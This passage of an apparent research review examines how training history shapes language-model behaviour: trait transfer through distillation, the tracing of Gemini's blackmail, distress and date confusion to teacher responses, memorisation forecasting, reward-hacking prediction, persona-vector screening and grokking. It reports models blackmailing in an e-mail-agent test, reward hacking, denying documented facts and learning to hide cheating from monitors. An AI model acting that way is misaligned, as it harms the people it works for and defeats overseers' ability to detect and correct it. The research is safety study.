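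Models also become able to pass on a preference and to acquire one at different points in training. In one set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, students wrote the text and learned from the probabilities a teacher gave each possible next token. Pythia checkpoints became able to pass on a preference for bears between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but able to acquire it only between steps 2,000 and 4,000. With number lists, transfer between copies of one checkpoint stayed weak until much later, then rose sharply at a time that varied from run to run. A failed transfer may therefore be due to the teacher, the student or both, and a weak transfer is poor evidence about whether two models are related.

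### Ten generations of students

Developers often train models on text written by other models that were themselves trained on model-written text. To test whether a trait survives such a chain, Vo and colleagues repeated the owl experiment over ten generations. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 90 examples that all mentioned owls, had it write 30,000 number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter. That student then wrote the number lists for the next student, and so on, so only the first teacher was fine-tuned on text containing the word "owl".

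The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Averaged over three lineages, the first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The rate fell by an average of about 10% of its previous value per generation, but the decline slowed from about 14% in the early generations to 7% in the later ones. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

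The trait also lasted longer in the models' activations than in their answers. The researchers measured how far each student's activations had shifted from the original model's, in the same direction as the shift that owl training caused in the teachers. In the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% of the teacher's in the later layers. Without the model's usual system prompt, these students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted towards the teachers'. Adding the tenth-generation students' average shift to the original model's activations made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. An investigator who tested only the students' answers without the system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait had disappeared.

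These lineages may not be typical. The researchers chose two of the three because the teachers' outputs were especially likely to pass the filter. Across eight teachers trained the same way but with different seeds, the share of usable outputs ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight mentioned owls in every answer. In another lineage, where the teacher mostly answered with words, few examples passed the filter and the trait disappeared immediately.

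*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied chains in which the training text could show the trait openly. With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and the rare increases usually made the models less coherent. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own outputs, and this growth disappeared when each cycle began from a fresh copy. So reusing rollouts as fine-tuning data, as OpenAI describes in the goblin case, would probably preserve a habit more often than amplify it, unless a reward also favoured the habit.

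### Dispositions in ordinary answers

Number lists are useful for experiments because they carry little meaning. But in practice, developers distil models on answers to ordinary questions, which can pass a trait to a student from another model family in many more ways. A behaviour that reaches a student this way even after filtering is a hereditary trait.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept a risk of harming people when this helped it meet its objectives, and another copy to avoid such risks. Both copies then answered the same science questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals, and used them to train student models from other base models. When the students made simulated business decisions, an IBM Granite student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harmful option 52% of the time, compared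 with 28% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher.

Tang and Yen used this set-up to test the divergence-token account. These tokens made up about 2% of the teachers' answers and included ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When training skipped them, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23 percentage points to 10. Skipping the same number of other tokens left a gap of 26 points. With Qwen as the student, skipping the divergence tokens reduced the gap only from 28 points to 20. In the earlier number experiments, skipping them had almost stopped the transfer. In ordinary answers, other tokens evidently carry the disposition too.

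The effect also persisted when a different model paraphrased all the answers. Subsequent preference tuning for safety made the students more cautious, but those of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those of the original Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same safety prompts instead made all of these students much less cautious. The transfer was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite students barely differed. The students' willingness to answer harmful requests also did not consistently follow the teacher's.

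### Swapping the teacher while keeping the prompts

In these experiments, researchers deliberately give the teacher a trait. Google DeepMind instead began with three unwanted behaviours in a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pretraining and SFT. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test where it worked as an e-mail agent and discovered information it could use as leverage. Filtering the SFT data had worked surprisingly badly, and the team wanted to know why.

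Its method, post-training diffing, compares two training pipelines by exchanging their parts. The other pipeline was Olmo 3's, whose SFT model did not show these behaviours. The team considered seven explanations, which make different predictions about what happens when Gemini trains on Olmo's prompts:

| Why filtering might fail | What the trait should depend on |
|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter | who wrote the responses |
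| Subliminal learning | who wrote the responses, provided teacher and student share starting weights |
| The data teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it imitates what pretraining text said about Gemini | who wrote the responses |
| The responses suggest an assistant of the kind that would also have the trait | who wrote the responses |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | the prompts and the pretrained model |
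| Some prompts encourage the trait whatever the response | the prompts |
| Pretraining has already fixed the trait | the pretrained model only |

The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of responses to them. One set was Olmo's original training data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same each time, any difference between the trained models had to come from the responses.

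Date confusion and blackmail appeared when training used responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it used Olmo's original responses. Across the three single teachers, students generally showed more of a trait when their teacher had more of it. These results rule out pretraining alone as the cause of the two traits, and Olmo's prompts were clearly enough to pass them on. A low blackmail rate could simply mean that a model failed to notice the opportunity. But the student trained on Olmo's original responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others and was the least likely to act on it.

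Distress followed a different pattern. It fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The team suspects that something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts or the responses to them contributed to the distress. Pretraining also seems to matter, since an Olmo model trained on Olmo's data showed much less distress than Gemini trained on the same data. The three traits therefore have at least two kinds of source, so a single tendency to behave like Gemini can't explain them all.

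### Replacing responses and deleting prompts

The team next tried to find which responses mattered. When it mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, while a small share was enough for blackmail. It then swapped responses within particular groups of prompts. Earlier, replacing the responses to 734 prompts had removed date confusion, but deleting those prompts had not. The same was true of blackmail for a group of 540 prompts where a response involved role-play.

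For each group, the team also ran the experiment in reverse, using Gemini's responses for that group and Olmo's for everything else. Gemini's responses to the date prompts were enough to produce date confusion, and its responses to the role-play prompts were enough to produce blackmail. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that students learn this readiness. But other groups could also produce blackmail. For example, blackmail increased with Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where either Gemini's response or the one in Olmo's data was a refusal.

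Replacing responses, unlike deleting them, also adds examples of different behaviour. These examples may have trained the trait away, so the success of replacement does not prove that the original responses were the main cause of the trait. The reverse experiment is better evidence that they could cause it.

A researcher later repeated the main steps with open models. The teacher was a Gemma model that blackmailed almost every time in a similar test, and the student was a Nemotron model from another company. Training the student on Gemma's responses to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's responses to those prompts with responses from a Qwen model reduced it to 8.7%, still above the Qwen model's own 2%.

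The same researcher studied censorship, using a Qwen teacher that denied 44% of documented facts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. A small Llama student trained on its responses to the general prompts denied about 35%, up from 1% before training. A filter had already removed every example it flagged as being about sensitive Chinese topics, only four in 20,000. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest responses from a Gemma model lowered the student's rate to around 5%, while adding the same prompts with the Qwen teacher's responses raised it to 48%.

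Gemma's tendency to blackmail did not transfer to a Qwen base model with 9 billion weights, whose blackmail rate stayed at 0% to 1%. It did not transfer to the small Llama model either, but that model often produced gibberish in the blackmail scenario, so its result is weak evidence about whether the disposition transferred. The Qwen base model did become more prone to distress when it learned from another Gemma model. A student can therefore inherit one trait from a family of teachers without inheriting another, and the rate in the Nemotron result may not be typical.

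### Does the student learn a character?

Google DeepMind's fourth explanation, that the responses suggest a certain kind of assistant, comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). That paper proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

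This may explain why models trained to write insecure code that users didn't ask for sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly sabotages code is unlikely to be kind in other respects. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggests bad character, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o's internals, which found that the feature that most strongly controlled this misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

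The model can also explain why filtering fails. Suppose that each of 10,000 responses is just 0.1% more likely to come from a character who doubts the date than from one who does not, and that the two characters start out equally likely. If the evidence from each response is independent, the odds for the doubter become

$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

Deleting 734 responses still leaves odds of about 10,500 to 1 for the doubter. But if they are replaced by 734 new responses that are each 2% less likely to come from the doubter, the new responses multiply those odds by $0.98^{734}$, and the result is about 260 to 1 against. This matches the experiments, where deletion had little effect and replacement reversed the outcome.

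However, these numbers are invented, and the same arithmetic would work if the responses contained faint traces of a single habit instead of clues to a whole character. The arithmetic also implies that a mixture of responses should switch the student quickly from one character to the other, but date confusion rose steadily as Gemini's share increased. Google DeepMind counts this as mild evidence for the persona model because many responses each seem to contribute a little, which is reasonable only if a student can blend characters. The persona model fits so many outcomes that it needs more specific predictions, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is.

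Some rival explanations have become weaker. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning unlikely because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro began from different weights. Results from Pythia and Llama show that different starting weights do not rule it out, but transfer through numbers has usually been much smaller between different models. The open replication also tested whether students imitate what they have read about their teacher. When the researcher removed every response that mentioned Google or Gemma, the Qwen student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as prone to distress.

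Mild examples that slip past the filter are harder to rule out. In the distress experiment, a stricter filter removed almost twice as many responses but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Most of the extra responses it removed were borderline, so there may be even milder examples that no filter detects. In the censorship experiment, responses on general politics may have taught the student something about China. Paraphrasing the responses does not rule out this kind of explanation, because a faithful paraphrase preserves faint differences in meaning. Tang and Yen also found that paraphrasing left many of the divergence tokens in place.

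The experiments can therefore trace a hereditary trait to a teacher, and sometimes to a few hundred of its responses, but not yet to the features of those responses that carry it. Researchers could look for these features by changing one at a time, such as tone, word choice or willingness to play a role, across all the responses and then retraining the student. Until someone identifies them, a developer who finds nothing wrong in the training text still needs to know which model wrote it and how that model behaves.

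## Using early training to predict later behaviour

Most of the experiments so far explain behaviour that researchers had already seen, which makes it easy to find a measurement that fits. Suppose a run yields 50 internal measurements unrelated to the behaviour, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing by luck near the time the behaviour appears. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Someone who names a single measurement before the run has only a 5% chance of being right by luck.

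Developers can use three kinds of evidence to predict a model's later behaviour. Smaller models trained on the same data are available before the main run starts, but the large model may not behave like them. Early checkpoints of the main run avoid that problem, but by then the developer has already used part of the planned compute. Internal signals, such as gradients or activations, can come from either source and may change before the behaviour does.

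### Which text a model will memorise

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) first posed the problem of predicting which sequences a large model will memorise. They counted a training sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then checked how well memorisation in smaller Pythia models and earlier checkpoints predicted what the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model had memorised.

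Precision is the share of the predictor's memorised sequences that the finished model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that the predictor also memorised. Recall matters more to a developer worried about private text, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a missed sequence means the developer pays to train a large model that leaks it.

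| Predictor | Share of the final model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B model, 16% of the way through | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model, 58% of the way through | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B model, 86% of the way through | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

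A forecast that the large model will memorise a sequence is usually right, but a forecast that it won't is unreliable. If the large model would memorise 1,000 private sequences, a forecast based on the 1.4-billion-weight model would typically miss 446 of them.

The 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues says that checkpoints predict final memorisation better than smaller finished models do. The table does not support this, because the smaller model has the higher recall at 58% of the compute. The claim may come from an earlier draft of the 2023 study, which overstated the checkpoints' recall because of an error in the analysis code.

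### Does a model remember later data better?

The Pythia team predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise data it saw later in training. To test this, *Pythia* (2023) counted the memorised sequences in each training batch. If every sequence has the same small chance of being memorised, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution. The counts fitted this distribution extremely well, so the team concluded that training order had little effect on memorisation.

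However, a good fit is weak evidence against a gradual trend. Suppose the expected count rises steadily from 9 per batch at the start of training to 11 at the end. The model then memorises 22% more of the last batches than of the first, but the variance of the counts is 10.3, still close to their mean of 10.

According to the position paper, two later studies with better methods confirmed the original prediction. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) analysed about 14,300 training sequences in the Pythia models. The other study was by Kuditipudi et al. (2026). The position paper presents this as a model of good practice because the researchers stated a hypothesis first and refined their methods after a null result.

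The reversal affects the advice in the 2023 memorisation study, which recommended putting sensitive text at the start of training so that an early checkpoint would show whether the model had memorised it. This advice assumed that the order of the training data made no difference. If models forget early data, putting the text first may prevent lasting memorisation, and the early checkpoint will give false positives. Memorisation also depends on more than recency. The position paper cites work by Duan and co-workers suggesting that models absorb text most readily when they are 10% to 20% of the way through training.

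In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs of memorisation inside the Pythia models. They studied 128 sequences for each model, half of them from a published list of memorised text. In the 1-billion-weight model, the average loss on memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data separated from the loss on comparison sequences by step 256. For rarer memorised sequences, this happened by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

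They also measured self-alignment, which is how closely the weight update from training on a sequence matches the direction that would most reduce the loss on that sequence. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, but they usually differ because the optimiser rescales the step for each weight. Self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the rest. A simple classifier predicted memorisation better with features of this kind than with the loss alone, especially early in training and in larger models.

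This is encouraging evidence for internal signals, but the researchers chose equal numbers of memorised and other sequences. Models don't memorise most of their training text, so a classifier with the same error rates would produce far more false alarms on a real corpus. The outcome is also less clear-cut because Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the listed sequences exactly on their own hardware.

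### Abilities that no available model has

An ability is harder to forecast if every existing model is still guessing, because a flat curve gives nothing to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got round this by fine-tuning the weaker models on the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than prompted ones do, and more fine-tuning examples raise that threshold further. The researchers fitted the pattern with

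$$\text{accuracy} = A\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B, \qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $E(D)$ is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. With invented values of $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.70$, a model fine-tuned on 400 examples begins to improve at a pretraining loss of 2.00, while the loss must fall to 1.78 for a model with five examples in its prompt.

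The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model, then compared its forecasts with results from models of 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out later checkpoints to find how far ahead the method worked. For exam questions, the first model to show the ability took 4.3 times as much compute to train as the largest model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. In mathematics, one forecast between two successful ones was off by more than 0.1.

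That tolerance can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Llama 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems. They put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-weight version, which they estimated would require about 325 billion weights. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss could change the predicted size by a factor of two or more. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test the forecast on.

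The method predicts later behaviour but does not explain much about it. The researchers do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there. The same uncertainty affects attempts to use a short burst of training to work out when a model gained an ability.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model may earn high rewards without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) studied this in models about the size of GPT-2. The study compared replies to the same prompt at successive checkpoints, and counted a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while an outside judge, a Claude model, gave a lower score. It then tested whether a statistical model could predict these changes from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including the reward, the judges' scores, reply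 length and how far the language model had drifted from its starting point.

The predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.82. This means the predictor gives a randomly chosen change that was reward hacking a higher risk score than a randomly chosen change that was not 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. ROC-AUC does not depend on how common reward hacking is, so it can make a warning system look more useful than it would be. Only about 38 of the 576 changes in the test set were reward hacking. The predictor caught 30 of them, but 150 of its 180 warnings were false.

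The test was also fairly easy because Abahana split the changes at random, so the same prompts and training runs contributed to both fitting and testing. The definition of reward hacking may help the predictor too. A reply with an unusually high judge score and an unusually low reward will tend to move towards the average on both measures next time. Its judge score then falls and its reward rises, which counts as reward hacking even if the change is only noise.

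In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of reward hacking before a training run begins. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's rollouts cheat. The initial rate of cheating was not enough to predict onset, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it. Onset also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied between repeated runs.

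Their simulator ignores the model's weights. For each training prompt it keeps the probabilities that a response will be correct, a cheat or something else, and updates them after each simulated batch:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ holds the probabilities for all prompts, $B_t$ is the batch of simulated responses, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the second lets cheating on one prompt make cheating more likely on others. The team learned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model, then simulated eight training recipes for a 4-billion-weight model.

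The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs of the target recipe was off by 23.5%, because a median of five runs is noisy. This is a strong result for a small simulator, but it does not show that the method could predict a new kind of cheating, because the large and small models trained on the same programming problems, which had loopholes the researchers already knew how to detect.

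### Screening data with persona vectors

Researchers can find some warning signs of later behaviour before fine-tuning begins. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers write a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and an automated process produces responses with and without it. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations for the two groups, much like the steering vectors in the owl experiments.

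To screen a training example, researchers compare its response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the response $y_0$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$\Delta = \big(h(x,y)-h(x,y_0)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the model's activation. A large positive $\Delta$ suggests that training on the example will strengthen the trait. According to Barez and colleagues, personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along these vectors, and the method can flag both whole datasets and single examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that it catches examples that filters based on language models miss.

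That could help with hereditary traits, which survive such filters. But someone must first name the trait to look for, so a screen for sycophancy would not have found the goblins. The vectors also depend on context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona. A vector taken from the ordinary assistant may therefore work less well when the model has another persona.

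### Acting on a warning during training

Barez and colleagues propose a four-step loop for using forecasts during a training run. Developers would first choose a quantity to monitor, an acceptable range for it and a planned response. They would check the quantity at each checkpoint and intervene if it left that range, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. They would then test whether the problem was gone and whether it came back with further training.

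Nobody has published a system that predicts a behaviour from early training and then intervenes to change it at scale, though researchers have demonstrated the separate steps. Persona vectors come closest for fine-tuning, since developers can use them to monitor a trait, flag data that may shift it and limit the shift. To limit the shift, developers add the vector to the activations during training, so that training changes the weights less in that direction. Data filtering is a tested intervention for pretraining, but the researchers who filtered out biological knowledge decided to do so before training, not in response to a warning.

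Setting the range may be the hardest step. A developer who stopped training at every warning from Abahana's predictor would usually stop unnecessarily. Another danger, as Deng and colleagues note, is that when developers include a monitor's verdict in the reward, models may learn to hide their cheating instead of giving it up.

Training could also change a model's internals so much that a monitor stops working. Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found little sign of this for three concepts used to study cheating on programming problems. Each concept's direction before reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its direction afterwards, where 1 means the directions are identical. A monitor built on the starting model could therefore remain valid, although this result does not show that it would give an early warning.

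### What a fair forward test requires

The main criticism in the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually study a mechanism in the finished model, then look back through the checkpoints for the first sign of it. The survey also applies this criticism to the LLC.

Studying only the runs that acquired an ability hides false alarms. Suppose 40 runs show a certain internal change, and only ten of them go on to acquire the ability. The change correctly predicted the ability a quarter of the time, but it would look like a perfect predictor to someone who examined only those ten runs.

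The memorisation and emergence studies avoided part of this problem by checking forecasts against models they had not used for fitting. Those models already existed, however, so the researchers could have known the answers while they were choosing their methods. In a fair forward test, they would publish the following before training starts:

- the behaviour, its score and the level that counts as onset
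- the signal, how to calculate it and the last checkpoint the forecast may use
- the forecast itself, as a range of steps with a probability, including the chance that the behaviour never appears
- the number of runs and seeds, with no option to drop unusual ones
- a simple rival forecast, such as one based on the loss or on the average onset in earlier runs

The runs should include some where the forecast is that nothing will happen. They should also differ in more than their seeds, because a lucky guess about one training recipe could be right every time that recipe is repeated.

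The second half of the *SimHack* study, published a month before the survey, meets some of these conditions. The team designed new prompt orders to delay cheating, chose four using only the simulator's predictions, and trained real models on them. On average, cheating began 96.6% later than with four standard orders. Across all eight orders, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

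These predictions were about training runs that had not yet happened. But the team had designed all the candidates to delay cheating, so some of the benefit may have come from the designs rather than from the simulator's choice among them. Training a few of the designs that the simulator ranked low would show how much its choice added. Deng and colleagues also made the forecasts and ran the tests themselves, on a set of problems they had already studied in hundreds of runs.

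A similar test of pretraining could use the smallest Olmicro model. Researchers would train it with several seeds and data mixtures, pause each run at step 1,000, publish a forecast of when a chosen ability will appear, and then finish the runs.

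## What history leaves for mechanism to explain

Even if a historical account passed a forward test like this, a critic could still argue that it is redundant once we have the weights. A model's weights and input determine the probability of every possible output, so two models with identical weights would behave identically even if their training histories differed.

Statisticians call this relationship conditional independence. Let $h$ be the training history, $\theta$ the final weights, $y$ the output and $x$ everything the model receives, including any hidden instructions. With the sampling settings held constant,

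$$p(y \mid x, \theta, h) = p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Training can affect a model's output only through the weights, which limits what anyone who explains a model by its history can claim. If a reward that OpenAI has since removed still influences a model's answers, it must have changed the weights, and a mechanistic study could in principle find that change.

But the formula takes the weights as given. To find out what a training procedure tends to produce, we have to average over the weights it might lead to:

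$$p(y \mid x, h) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta$$

The first factor describes how a finished model turns inputs into outputs, and the second describes how likely a history is to produce that model. The redundancy argument concerns only the first factor, so it leaves open why training produced these weights and what different data would have produced. Tinbergen also treated mechanism and development as separate questions.

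The argument also leaves resemblances between models unexplained. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both mention goblins. A complete account of each model's weights would explain its habit, but the resemblance would still look like a coincidence. Only a shared source, such as a reward or a set of rollouts, would explain it. Biderman and colleagues add that an account of a training process applies to every model the process produces, whereas an account of one set of weights applies to one model.

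Another reply is practical: having the weights lets us compute the output for any prompt we choose, but we can't try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. We can use training history to choose which ones to try. For example, most uses of "elucidate" in Tülu 3's training data come from a programming dataset, and knowing this gives us a good reason to test that word. Trott takes a moderate position, treating a model's causal history as one part of a web of evidence in which different kinds of explanation support each other.

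### Neurons that looked important

Studying training can show that researchers have misread a mechanism. Researchers have often explained what an image classifier is doing by pointing to its class-selective neurons, such as those that respond mainly to cats. A common measure of selectivity is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

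Experiments that removed selective neurons from trained networks gave conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that such experiments can't show whether a network needed to learn selectivity. They instead added a selectivity penalty to the loss, so that networks had to learn with less of it.

In one network, the penalty on selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In another, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not change accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. The researchers also found that the networks mostly had not moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Biderman and colleagues summarise this work by saying that selective neurons damage performance, which fits the first network better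 than the second.

If networks don't need class-selective neurons, it is odd that they learn them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell over the next few epochs, though not to zero. It stayed high in the last group of layers, where the network continued to depend on it.

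The researchers then applied a strong penalty to selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Accuracy was lower throughout training if the penalty began at the start, but almost normal if it began after one epoch or later. The selective neurons in these layers of a finished network therefore seem to be left over from a brief period when they were useful. Someone who studied only the finished network could find that these neurons were dispensable, but not why they were there.

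The two studies seem to disagree about whether suppressing selectivity from the start does harm, probably because their penalties differed in strength. Ranadive and colleagues also found little effect with a weak penalty. They slightly overstate their case in calling early selectivity necessary, because networks slowly recovered when they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs.

The researchers suspect that a new network behaves almost like a single linear layer, and that its later layers can therefore reuse crude guesses about the class from earlier ones. They don't know how this helps the network learn. They also warn that their results may not apply to language models.

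### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A similar check applies to sparse autoencoders, a popular method for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, much as a crosscoder does for several checkpoints. Researchers often ask a language model to describe what each feature responds to, then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. A high score suggests that the feature is meaningful, but it doesn't show that the model learned it.

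In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with its checkpoint from step 0, before any learning, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

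In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and far better than the control. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest model than in the largest. A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still responds consistently to its input. If "cat" always causes the same pattern of activation, an autoencoder can find a "cat" feature even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

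In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In random networks, features still responded to only one or a few tokens. The average description score did not reflect this difference, and the researchers don't conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless.

Comparing a trained model with its starting point is one of the simplest uses of training history, since it needs only two checkpoints. If a feature is already present at step 0, training did not create it. Biderman and colleagues note that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model, also look plausible on untrained networks. However, the step-0 checkpoint may not be the strictest comparison. On several measures, random networks whose weights matched the trained model's in size resembled the trained model more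 closely than the step-0 checkpoint did.

### One jump, three phases

In other cases, studying a mechanism corrects the history. A good example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power and co-workers first reported it in small transformers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during the delay.

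"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap round as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it failed on the rest. At around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. An investigator who saw only this accuracy curve would say that the network learned to add at about that point.

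By analysing the finished weights, the researchers found that the network was using trigonometry. It turns each number into a set of angles, one for each of several frequencies $k$. It then combines the angles for the inputs $a$ and $b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

For the right answer, every term is 1. The network needs several frequencies because a single one can't clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. The main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, while the right answer would score 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

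Interventions confirmed this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

Knowing the mechanism allowed them to define progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before an apparently sudden change in behaviour. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces this idea to work in 2022 on a different artificial task. Nanda and colleagues used two such measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on training examples when those five frequencies are missing, so it shows how well the network can do by memorising. They applied both to earlier points in training:

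| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the second phase, the network gradually moved from memorised answers to the trigonometric method, even on examples it already got right. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came in the third phase, when the network discarded what it had memorised. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, probably caused both changes. The trigonometric method needs less weight than memorisation, so shrinking favours it.

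Studying the mechanism therefore changes our account of when the event happened and what it was. A plot of accuracy would not have shown that the network began building its method at about epoch 1,400, or that the jump near epoch 10,000 mostly marks the removal of something else.

However, the researchers could calculate these measures for epoch 1,400 only because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and another run may end up with different ones. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. So grokking shows how a mechanism can explain a training history after the fact, but not yet how it could give early warning.

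### Predicting what different training would do

A theory of mechanisms can also predict the effects of training that nobody has tried. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that weight decay favours efficient circuits, which give equally confident answers with smaller weights. A circuit that memorises becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store every new example, while a circuit that has learned the rule doesn't have to change.

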